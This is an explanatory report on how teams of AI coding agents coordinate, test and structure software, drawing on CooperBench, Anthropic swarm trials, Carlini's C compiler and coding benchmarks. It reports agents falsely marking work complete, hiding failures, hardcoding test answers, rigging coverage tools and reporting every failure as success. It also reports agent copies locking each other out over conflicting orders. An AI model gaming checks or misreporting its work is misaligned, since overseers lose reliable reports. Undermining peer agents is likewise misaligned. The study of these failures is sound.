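Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, yet pairs that could exchange messages succeeded no more often than pairs that couldn't. Messages did reduce textual conflicts. For GPT-5, the share of tasks that passed after an ordinary git merge was 13.9% without messages and 20.4% with them. After the benchmark resolved the easy conflicts, both figures were 27.9%.

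Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to write. Their agents were fairly good at agreeing on where to edit. Pairs that started with a plan had merge conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others, and the pairs that avoided conflicts named more files and line numbers. This agreement keeps git from reporting a conflict, but it doesn't make the two features work together.

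In one task, two agents had to extend a function in Jinja, a tool that fills web pages with data. The function groups the items in a list, for instance users by city. One agent had to add an option, off by default, that treats "CA" and "ca" as different places. The other had to add an option for reversing the order. Both changes belonged in the same few lines, so the agents exchanged ten messages, over 3,000 words in all, about line numbers and who would edit first. The second agent then added both options to its own version and reported that the case-sensitive option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the error. They had never confirmed the default with each other, which would have taken one sentence.

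A clean merge can also lose code. In another task, one agent added functions for registering filters while its partner rewrote the class next to them. The partner predicted a clean merge, and git reported no conflicts, but the merged file lacked the new functions and the program failed when it tried to import them.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later marked it complete, but the check was missing from the merged code, and its partner had no way to verify this. The remaining 26% were failures in the communication itself, such as an unanswered direct question.

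Stanford HAI reprints an exchange from the first group. One agent warned its partner not to add a certain entry because it would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that entry. The merge kept the partner's version, which was wrong.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training plays a part. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible with users who may mislead them, but an agent working in an isolated copy of the code has to rely on such claims. The researchers suggest making agents' promises checkable, for instance by having them paste a function's exact first line, with its name and inputs, into their messages. They had already improved the prompt repeatedly in response to failures, but report only marginal gains.

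### Swarms that build a game

The models tested in CooperBench are now about a year old, and the teams were tiny. Anthropic has since run larger experiments with its own newer models. In its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and repository.

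Anthropic tried three prompts. In the simplest, it told the agents to form teams and work together. In another, it specified the kinds of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games and their need for human direction.

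Anthropic changed only the wording of its prompt, so the fact that adding a chief executive didn't help doesn't necessarily contradict Lin's view that Cursor's flat team had trouble because it lacked hierarchy. Going by Anthropic's description, the chief executive had the same tools and access as the other agents, whereas Cursor's planners and workers differed in what they saw and what they could change.

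The models did differ in how they shared code. Anthropic measured what fraction of pull requests the swarm had merged by the end and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and they did much worse as the swarm grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and they left most of them open. Many of these conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

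Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared files.

Dividing work by file, as the overlap count supports, evidently helps prevent textual conflicts, but it doesn't stop two agents from making incompatible assumptions in separate files. Anthropic doesn't say how well the parts of the games fitted together, so a high merge rate here shows only that changes were merged. Sonnet 5's result suggests that newer models can share files and still make progress, so CooperBench's figures may not apply to the models of late 2026. No one outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment.

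Anthropic had an easier time with a swarm that searched for security flaws, because an agent that missed a flaw didn't damage the other agents' work.

### Agents that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". This would be a remarkable coincidence among people, but copies of a model differ only in their contexts and surrounding software, which are nearly identical at the start of a run.

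This makes overlap more likely than in the overlap count, which assumed that agents choose at random. If most agents consider the same task the obvious place to begin, they will converge on the same few files. Anthropic saw something similar when it asked each member of a swarm to build something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler able to compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

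In principle, the same tendency could weaken Yan's argument. Two copies of a model may both store prices in cents without communicating, because that model usually does. But the paired agents in CooperBench were also copies of the same model and still often made incompatible choices, so similarity evidently isn't enough to prevent conflicts, probably because the agents' contexts diverge as soon as they begin different tasks. It would be easy to measure how often copies agree on such conventions by default, and this would show how much needs to be written down before a swarm starts.

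### Orders that cannot both succeed

Sometimes the instructions conflict. Anthropic had seen this in real use and recreated it by telling three copies of a model to port the same Python program, each to a different language. None knew about the others at first. Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately impeding it. The copies undermined each other's work and defended their own, in some cases by locking the others out.

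Over 120 four-hour runs per model, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98% ended in a truce, and in many successful runs the agents cleaned up after themselves and asked a human to step in. Anthropic doesn't attribute the truces to greater capability as such, because agents running its strongest models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

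Better merging would not have helped, because the program could be written in only one language. A team with a single root planner is less prone to this problem, since one agent assigns all the tasks. The risk is greater when several people in a company each send agents to the same repository without telling each other.

### Misunderstanding without parallel work

Agents also misunderstand each other when they take turns. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures in teams of agents on coding, mathematics and general tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure by studying 150 run records in detail, and their human annotators agreed closely with one another. They then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 records from seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT.

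*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises the three groups that the 14 kinds of failure fall into. The first is faults in system design, such as agents that ignore their task or role and teams that have no rule for stopping. The second is misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or drifting away from the task. The third is verification failures, where checks of the results are missing or incorrect.

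*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reports a new count of the labels in 1,642 of these records. Design faults appear in 58.1%, verification failures in 55.2% and misalignment in 53.3%. Many records contain more than one of these, and about a quarter contain none. The models were from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

The taxonomy also barely covers parallel editing. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the taxonomy came from systems in which the agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports that a search of 600 records found no instance of one kind of fault that arises when agents use shared data at the same time.

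Misalignment appears in half of the records, which supports Yan's view that agents pass information to each other badly. But it is this common even where agents seldom edit at the same time, so having a single writer can't fully prevent it. A lone writer can still misread or ignore a helper's report.

### Separate copies and tasks in order

In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) gave agents the usual tools software engineers use to work in parallel. Their system, CAID, has a manager that writes none of the main code and several agents called engineers. The manager works out which parts of the project depend on which others. It assigns a part only when everything that part depends on is finished and merged, so the engineer can see the decisions it has to build on. If two files depend on each other, one engineer gets both.

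Each engineer works in its own copy of the repository and must fix any failing tests before submitting a change. If the change conflicts with the main version, the same engineer fetches the latest code and resolves the conflict. The manager also puts some popular files off limits, including the one that lists a package's contents.

Geng and Neubig tested CAID on Commit0-Lite, where agents must fill in the missing code of 16 Python libraries, and on PaperBench, where they must reproduce research papers. The headline gains over a single agent, 14.7 points on the libraries and 25.6 on the papers, both came from MiniMax 2.5, which had done badly alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about six points on each, rising from 53.1% to 59.1% on the libraries and from 57.2% to 63.3% on the papers. GLM 4.7 gained less on the libraries, and that improvement could be due to chance.

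With Claude, CAID cost about twice as much as a single agent on the papers and four times as much on the libraries. It was also slower, averaging 26 minutes per library compared with less than 12 for the single agent. Engineers work in parallel, but their changes must be merged and tested one at a time. Doubling a single agent's limit to 200 steps barely helped, so extra steps alone don't explain CAID's gains, although CAID used over 300 steps on an average library.

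Geng and Neubig tested what the separate copies contributed by putting all the engineers in one shared folder and having the manager assign them different files and warn them against interfering with each other. This arrangement scored 56.1% on the libraries, halfway between the single agent and full CAID, and 55.5% on the papers, slightly worse than the single agent.

Going from two to four engineers improved results on the libraries, but eight did worse than four. On a library called simpy, four engineers with separate files passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight, the manager gave several engineers different functions in the same file, and the team passed 44.3%. The overlap count predicts this kind of problem, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence because results can vary widely between runs of the same system. On another library, two such runs passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, because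 in the worse run the manager never assigned the file that most of the others depended on.

CAID addresses conflicting decisions, since an engineer usually starts from merged code that contains the relevant choices. But engineers working at the same time still cannot see each other's work. The library tasks prevent most disagreements because the names of most functions, their inputs and the tests come from a library that people have already finished. The research papers provide no such framework, so the manager has to work out the structure before dividing up the tasks.

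## How software can pass its tests and still be wrong

Geng and Neubig could grade their agents' libraries because people had already written tests for those libraries. Most teams of agents have to write at least some of their own tests, and in a swarm those tests largely replace the person who would otherwise read each change. If the tests don't catch that a program is wrong, the team can finish it without a merge conflict or failed test.

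### What a passing test establishes

By November 2025, researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab had built more than 15 applications with five coding agents and similar tools, and had recorded every failure. In one of their examples, a shop wants to take 10% off the whole order when the total is over $40, but an agent may instead take 10% off each item that costs more than $40.

The intention is what the shopkeeper wants. The specification is the written version of it, perhaps only "10% off over $40", which fits both readings. A test might check that a single $50 item is priced at $45. An oracle is whatever determines whether the output is correct. Here it is the expected price of $45, but a trusted older program could also supply the answer.

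Both readings give $45 for the $50 item, so both versions pass the test. So does a program that charges $45 for everything.

| Program | One item at $50 (expected $45) | Two items at $30 (expected $54) | One item at $40 (expected $40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% off whole orders over $40 | $45 | $54 | $40 |
| 10% off each item over $40 | $45 | **$60** | $40 |
| 10% off whole orders of $40 or more | $45 | $54 | **$36** |
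| Always charges $45 | $45 | **$45** | **$45** |

Only the first program is correct (the wrong prices are in bold). The test with one $50 item doesn't reject any of the others, but the remaining two tests together reject them all. In general, if the tested inputs are x₁ to xₙ and the expected outputs are y₁ to yₙ, passing shows that a program p belongs to the set

T = {p : p(x₁) = y₁, …, p(xₙ) = yₙ}

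If the expected outputs are right, T contains every correct program, along with many wrong ones. Each useful test makes T smaller. But a program could pass all three tests in the table by pricing those three baskets correctly and charging nothing for any other. A test suite is therefore a partial specification that doesn't cover inputs nobody thought to try.

If one of the expected outputs is wrong, T excludes the correct programs.

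### Missing requirements and shared mistakes

Software can pass its tests and still fail a requirement that nobody thought to test. DAPLab describes a journal app that was supposed to use an outside AI service to summarise the user's entry. The agent used a placeholder access key instead of asking for a real one, so every call failed, and the app displayed a stock sentence about having a good day. A test that only checked for a summary on the page would pass. The missing requirement is that the app should tell the user when the service fails. DAPLab found that agents repeatedly hid errors like this to keep the app running.

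A test can also repeat the coder's mistake. Suppose the agent that discounts each item separately writes a test that expects two $30 items to cost $60. The test passes despite the fault. If a later agent corrects the discount, the test will fail, and that agent may undo the correction.

Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent gets its expected values from somewhere other than the code. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) asked a model to judge whether expected values were right. The model accepted correct values less often when the code had a bug, because it tended to follow what the code did. In one case it rejected the right answer and gave −2 instead, which it had taken from the faulty code.

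The problem remains two years after that experiment. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise. It also notes that people often judge generated tests by whether they pass and how much of the code they run. A test that expects faulty code's wrong answer does well by both measures.

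### A charge of twelve pence

Two modules can each pass their own tests but produce a wrong result together. Suppose one agent writes the basket module for a British shop, which adds up the prices and returns 12.50, meaning £12.50. Another agent writes the payment module, which takes this total and sends it to the bank as a whole number of pence.

The payment agent has to test its work before the basket exists, so it writes a mock, which stands in for another component and returns a prepared answer. Since this agent assumes amounts are in pence, its mock basket returns 1250. The payment module sends 1250 to the bank, so the test passes.

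After the merge, the real basket replaces the mock. The payment module receives 12.50, drops the fraction and charges the customer 12 pence.

| What runs | Expected | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real basket alone | 12.50 | 12.50 | Pass |
| Real payment module with the mock basket | 1250 pence | 1250 pence | Pass |
| Real basket and real payment module | 1250 pence | 12 pence | Fail |

Either convention would have worked if both agents had used it. The mock reflects what the payment agent assumed about the basket, and neither test suite checks that assumption against the real basket.

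The test in the last row of the table catches the fault. It puts items priced at £4.50 and £8 into the real basket, runs the real payment module, and replaces only the bank with a stand-in that records the amount charged. The expected charge of 1250 pence has to be calculated from the item prices. If an agent had the test check that the charge equals the basket's total, a £12 order would pass, because the test would compare the basket's 12, in pounds, with a charge of 12, in pence.

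A smaller test would also expose the error. It would put the same items in the real basket and check that the basket returns 1250, as the mock does. This test fails without running the payment module.

Mocks are still useful, since a test shouldn't charge a real card and agents working in parallel often have nothing else to test against. But *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks when they changed code in real projects. It suggests that the resulting tests may be easier to generate but worse at checking real interactions. That is plausible, but counting mocks doesn't show how many faults they hid.

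### Parts that nobody joined

Two developers of agent platforms have described such failures in their own projects. Both accounts are anecdotes, and both developers have products to promote.

In *Beyond Vibe Coding*, Santosh Kumar Radha (2026) describes the first time his company ran more than 30 agents in parallel. They produced a pull request that compiled and looked clean, but one agent had built its entire interface on a module that another agent had never made available to the rest of the project. The tests passed because they used a mock in place of the module. In a later build, another module passed 119 tests, but this time a reviewer agent noticed that it lacked the one line that would have let other programs use it.

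Raph reports the other case in *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*. Raph was directing agents building SAM, a platform where a user describes a task and a coding agent carries it out on a rented machine. The feature took eight pull requests. The user-facing code had 828 passing tests, and an automated reviewer had commented on every pull request.

When Raph submitted the first real task, the platform rented the machine, set it up and marked the task as in progress. Half an hour later, the coding agent had still not received its first instruction. The function that was supposed to create a session for the agent only recorded that a session existed. The agent started only when someone opened the session in a browser, but the feature was meant to work without anyone watching.

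Each of the eight tasks was written on the assumption that another would deliver the instruction to the agent. The specification didn't explain how the instruction would get there, and the documentation described a design that no one had built. The repair took about 629 lines. One test that submitted a task and waited for the agent to act would have exposed the fault.

Raph admits that this is a textbook case for integration testing, which means testing parts together, but argues that agents make such gaps more likely. They build what the specification describes without questioning what it leaves out, and their many tests create false confidence. One project isn't enough to show that agents leave gaps between tasks more often than people, who also leave them. But the risk should be higher in a swarm like Cursor's, where only a planner can notice a missing connection.

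### Code fitted to the tests

An agent can also make a test pass without doing the work. The program that always charges $45 is a crude example. John Regehr (2026) reports in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* that he has seen models write the answers to specific test cases into a program, omit inconvenient benchmarks and rig the tool that measures how much code the tests run. In one of Radha's builds, an agent wrote a formatting check that reported every failure as a success.

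Often the problem is less blatant. An agent revises its code until the tests pass and then stops, so the code may be no more general than the tests require.

The usual way to detect software that passes its tests but is still wrong is to have someone else grade it with held-out tests, which the agents never see. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long coding jobs, agents can see tests of individual features, while the held-out tests combine those features as a real user might. *SpecBench* subtracts the held-out pass rate from the visible one and calls the difference the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. The reward hacking gap grows as the tasks become more complex.

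The name is slightly misleading, because code written without cheating would also produce a gap. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a held-out test that needs ten of them will pass about 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or 60%. That is 35 points lower than the rate for a single feature. Someone has to read the code that failed to tell the two causes apart. For a customer, though, either cause means that the visible tests overstated how well the software worked.

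### A compiler written against tests

Carlini's C compiler is a good case for studying how much a team of agents can achieve when guided by tests, because anyone can inspect the result. Sixteen agents wrote it without internet access. Carlini specified some of the design but left the details to them.

The team used lock files instead of a planner. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, such as one named after the part of the compiler that reads "if" statements. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. The agent then did the work, merged the other agents' changes into its own copy, pushed the result and removed its lock. Because each task had its own lock, the agents avoided the waiting that had slowed Cursor's flat team.

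The tests determined what the agents worked on. Carlini writes that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and added tests to catch them. Because the agents had limited context, he made the tests print only a few lines and save the rest to a file. The word ERROR and the reason appeared on the same line so that an agent could search for them.

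Agents would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which made it easy to see if a change had broken something, but samples differed between agents. Sixteen independent 10% samples would together cover about 81% of the tests, so the fast option could reduce the number of full runs but not replace them.

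This worked until the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel was effectively one enormous test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as the oracle. His script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the fault lay outside that selection. If it didn't, the script compiled some of the suspect files with GCC instead and tried again. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent comparison, counted 2,844 C files in a standard kernel build. An agent that halved the number of suspect files each time could find a single miscompiled file in about 12 rounds. This method let different agents look for different bugs. Some faults appeared only when two particular files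 were compiled together, and the agents needed another technique to find those pairs.

By the end, the compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. It could build Linux and several other large programs, and compile and run the game Doom.

Carlini acknowledges that the compiler couldn't compile every project. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, and he used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with every optimisation on, the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's with every optimisation off. Its code for one stage of starting Linux on an ordinary PC took over 60 kilobytes, exceeding Linux's 32-kilobyte limit, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage, which Carlini describes as cheating. He tried hard to fix several of these limitations, with only partial success.

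The introductory page of Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler* has one paragraph written by a human, which advises against using the code because "None of it has been validated for correctness". The agents wrote the rest of the page, including a list of limitations. One is that the compiler accepts a C keyword for data that several parts of a program may change at once, but then treats the data as ordinary. A program that relies on the keyword would compile without any warning and might occasionally corrupt its data.

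### What outsiders found

The first fault outsiders reported involved the example on the introductory page, a program that prints one line of text. *CCC vs GCC* reports that the example failed on new installations of two common versions of Linux because the compiler didn't look in the right place for two standard files. Carlini's test machines presumably had a setup that hid the fault.

In the same comparison, the compiler accepted all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,000 broken references and produced no kernel. Carlini may have used GCC's linker, so this doesn't refute his claim that his kernel ran, but it does show how much a result can depend on the surrounding tools.

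SQLite, a widely used database program, gave correct answers when the tester built it with the agents' compiler. But a set of 42 operations took over two hours, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds for an unoptimised GCC build. A single query took almost all of that time, and the other 41 operations together were roughly ten times slower than with GCC. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the slow query to inefficient instructions repeated about a billion times. That explanation must be incomplete, because the GCC build finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too little time for a billion passes through SQLite's main loop. The slow build was probably doing different work to reach the same answer, which a test that compares only answers would not detect.

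Carlini made one agent responsible for producing efficient programs, but he describes no test that measured how fast those programs ran. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that a compiler writer examined the machine code and found that one standard optimisation was in the source but had no effect. Regehr guesses that the agents would have done much better if the tests had counted the instructions the compiled programs executed and compared the count with that of programs compiled by GCC.

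The blog Shape of Code found the source surprisingly well organised, and the compiler handled many rare features of C. Its main weakness was that it accepted many programs a C compiler must reject, such as those that do arithmetic on certain compound types or contain conflicting declarations of the same name. The blog attributes this to the model's training on code that already compiles. The tests may also have contributed, because building programs like SQLite and Redis doesn't show whether a compiler rejects invalid code.

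Chris Lattner (2026) reviews the compiler's design in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner built Clang, one of GCC's main rivals, and now works at Modular, which makes AI software. He compares the compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team and calls that remarkable. He praises its conventional structure and documentation, but thinks several design choices served the tests more than general use.

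Lattner gives three examples. The code generator is a "toy", and the optimiser rereads finished assembly text instead of working on the compiler's internal form of the program. The parser, which works out the structure of the source code, handles errors badly and gets some unusual cases wrong. The compiler also apparently doesn't read the system's header files, which declare the standard functions, and instead has the parts needed for its tests built in. Lattner considers this last fault the most serious and concludes that the compiler won't generalise well beyond its tests. Some of his other criticisms concern architectural errors, but a program with such errors can still behave correctly.

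Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, tested that kind of conclusion. His group had created the tools Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random valid C programs to look for miscompilations, cases where a compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. YARPGen works out in advance what each program should print, but Csmith can't, so its users compile each program with two compilers and compare the results. A report on the project's GitHub page had already found 14 miscompilations in 101 Csmith programs and 5 in 101 YARPGen programs.

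Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen, reduced each failing program to a few lines and had Codex fix the compiler. One bug came from assuming that a number keeps its value when converted to a smaller type, although 300 becomes 44 in an 8-bit type. A program could then take the wrong branch. After 11 fixes, he found no more miscompilations in about 200,000 random programs from each tool. In his later post, he put the number of such bugs at 34 but didn't explain how that fits with the 11 fixes.

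Regehr points out that the compiler could easily have been so specialised for its tests that no modest repair would make it work more generally, but this wasn't true for the part of C that his tools generate. This result weakens Lattner's prediction but doesn't refute it, because the random programs don't cover everything that Lattner criticised. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) also warn that a test generator stops finding bugs because of its own biases, not because the compiler has none left. And Regehr checked only that Codex's fixes seemed to work.

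Human compiler writers make such mistakes too. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested a range of compilers with Csmith, and every one silently produced wrong code. But Regehr says the agents' bugs were mostly basic ones that a person might make after reading the C standard carelessly, and he doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC. He is confident that the agents would have avoided them if their tests had included the two tools.

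### 282 tests and an outside suite

In a much smaller project, the agents chose the tests. In February 2026, a programmer used six agents, two each from Claude, Codex and Gemini, to write a database program in the style of SQLite. Over three days they produced about 19,000 lines of Rust and 282 tests, all of which passed. More than half of the project's 154 commits were only for claiming, releasing or cleaning up tasks.

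The programmer never claimed to have replaced SQLite and at first skipped outside test suites, certain that the program would fail. When readers asked if it worked, the programmer tried SQLLogicTest, a public collection of database queries with known answers. The program passed 64 queries. In one file of over 1,000 queries, most of its failures came from missing features, such as queries nested inside other queries.

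Missing features are forgivable in a three-day project, but a reader also found bugs in the features the program did have. In SQL, a database query language, NULL marks a missing value, and joining it to the word "hello" should give NULL. The program returned "NULLhello" instead, and it crashed when checking whether NULL was greater than 5.

These agents had an excellent way to check their work, because they could run the real SQLite and compare answers. That comparison would have exposed both faults immediately, but apparently none of the 282 tests used the inputs that triggered them. Carlini's agents worked mostly from test suites that other people had built up over years. The two projects' budgets differ too much for a fair comparison of their tests, but passing 282 tests was clearly weak evidence that the code was correct when the agents had chosen all of them. Cursor later avoided this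 problem in its own database experiment by grading its swarms on a SQL test suite that the agents couldn't see.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail software that works. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. An agent has to repair the code from a description of the fault, and it succeeds if its code passes hidden tests taken from the original human repair.

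OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, and the share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the remaining problems.

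In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the code. In one problem, the task is to make a tool's diagrams of Python programs show more information about the programs' data. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails because the import breaks before any test runs.

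In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. In one case, a human repair had fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

OpenAI sells coding agents, so it benefits when a failure is blamed on the test rather than the model, but the benchmark is public and anyone can check these examples. OpenAI also reported, against its own interest, that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description barely hinted at, and the model reproduced it in its reasoning from the project's release notes, so passing the test showed that it had seen the answer in training.

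OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many of these have tests that are too strict, but others have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. Engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review where agents examined the tasks and a human made the final judgement. This suggests that the agents were less likely than the engineers to notice when a test checked too little.

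A team of agents has no good automatic response to a test so strict that it rejects correct programs. If the harness lets agents edit the tests, they can weaken the tests and hide real failures. If it doesn't, an agent may have to introduce an error into a correct program to get it accepted.

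## Architectural errors and how to measure them

An architectural error is a fault in how a program's parts divide the work and connect to each other. It makes later changes difficult or unsafe, though the program may still behave correctly today. Some badly built programs would therefore pass even a test suite that checked for the right answer to every possible input.

A bug, by contrast, is behaviour that is wrong now, and a missing feature is wanted behaviour that hasn't been built. Like an architectural error, a style fault such as a confusing name or an overlong line leaves the behaviour correct, but a programmer can usually fix it without changing the rest of the program. The first design of Cursor's browser, which had no room for JavaScript, was an architectural error.

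### One rule in three modules

Suppose three agents build a shop's checkout, invoices and refunds at the same time. The shop gives 10% off orders over $40, and each agent writes that rule into its own module. A customer who orders $100 of goods pays $90, gets an invoice for $90 and, after returning everything, receives $90. All the tests pass, and their expected values are correct.

Then the shop raises the discount to 15%. An agent searches for the old rule, finds it in the checkout and the invoices, and updates both along with their tests. It misses the refund module because that code subtracts a tenth of the total instead of multiplying it by 0.9. The customer now pays $85 and gets $90 back. The refund module's tests pass because they still expect $90.

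No test of the shop's behaviour could have revealed the fault before the change. A program with three copies of the rule gives the same output for every input as a program with one copy, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them. A test that places an order and returns it would pass before the change and fail afterwards because of the mismatch.

The risk grows with the number of copies. If an agent updates each copy correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of making 20 rule changes without a mistake is about 67% with one copy (0.98²⁰) and about 30% with three (0.98⁶⁰).

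### Checks that look at structure

Some checks examine the code instead of its output. A dependency rule, for example, makes the build fail if one module uses another that it shouldn't. If the shop had allowed only a pricing module to read the list prices, the refund agent would have had trouble calculating its own discount. But somebody has to think of the rule before the agents start.

Duplication measures count the lines that appear more than once, often ignoring differences in names. They would probably find the copies in the checkout and the invoices but miss the one in the refunds, which has a different form. They also raise false alarms. If students and staff both happen to get 10% off, combining the two rules would cause trouble as soon as the shop changed one.

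The most direct check for architectural errors is to make some changes to the code and record how many succeed, what they cost and what they break. This is expensive, and the result depends on which changes the tester chooses, but the other checks measure only signs of the harm these errors cause.

### Nineteen features in one class

The more common measures can look good while a design goes wrong, as one developer's trial shows. *Nineteen Features, Zero Architecture*, by fffej, describes a script that ran Codex in a loop to build a library for retrying failed operations. In each round, the model chose the next feature and wrote a specification, the code and its tests. The script merged the work if the tests passed and discarded it if they failed.

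After nineteen features (an off-by-one error prevented the twentieth), the library was usable but limited. It had fourteen times as much test code as product code. The tests covered 80% of the lines, and the average function was just under three lines long. But the model had attached every feature to a single class, and creating an object of that class could take thirteen inputs. One test raised the coverage figure even though it only set a time limit of 25 milliseconds, ran an operation that did nothing, and never checked the result.

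fffej argues that each feature was a reasonable addition to the code as it stood, and that no one was asking if the whole design still made sense. A human reviewer, by this account, would have split the class after three or four features. That is plausible, but this was a single run with nothing to compare it with. The loop always asked for another feature and never for a better structure. fffej also calls it an unfair test, because the script deliberately left out the checks a real team would have.

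### Agents that extend their own code

A benchmark can repeat this kind of trial under controlled conditions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems divided into a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its code from the previous checkpoint, but not its earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure.

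In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The tool must first handle only Python, then also JavaScript and C++, then search by code structure, and eventually handle three more languages. An agent that writes Python's rules into the core of the tool will have to rework it repeatedly. Keeping each language in a separate part avoids this rework.

The researchers measured two kinds of decay. The first, erosion, shows how far a program's complexity has collected in a few tangled functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and so grows with every "if":

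mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

A function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. If the program's other ten functions each have nine lines and a complexity of 2, their masses are 6 each, and erosion is 200/260, or 0.77. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

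None of the 15 models passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The table gives results for nine of them.

| Model | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Checkpoints with core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
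| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GLM 5.1 | 9.7% | 40.3% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Composer 2 | 6.1% | 52.6% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The scores in the first column are so low partly because every checkpoint repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can fail every later checkpoint in a problem. GPT 5.5's score rises to 28.1% when the repeated tests are left out.

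Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, the main function in Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, as it gained a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, which averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity. The agents' code averaged 0.68 and 0.44.

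These figures compare agents with people only roughly. The researchers based many of the 137 patterns on faults they had seen in agents' code, which biases the verbosity measure against agents. They also report that erosion grows five times faster in agents' code, but they compare an agent's checkpoint, which adds a whole feature to a small program, with a sampled commit from people's code, which may change a few lines of a large one. Erosion also doesn't detect every bad structure, and fffej's library would probably have scored well because of its three-line functions.

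### Following a real project's history

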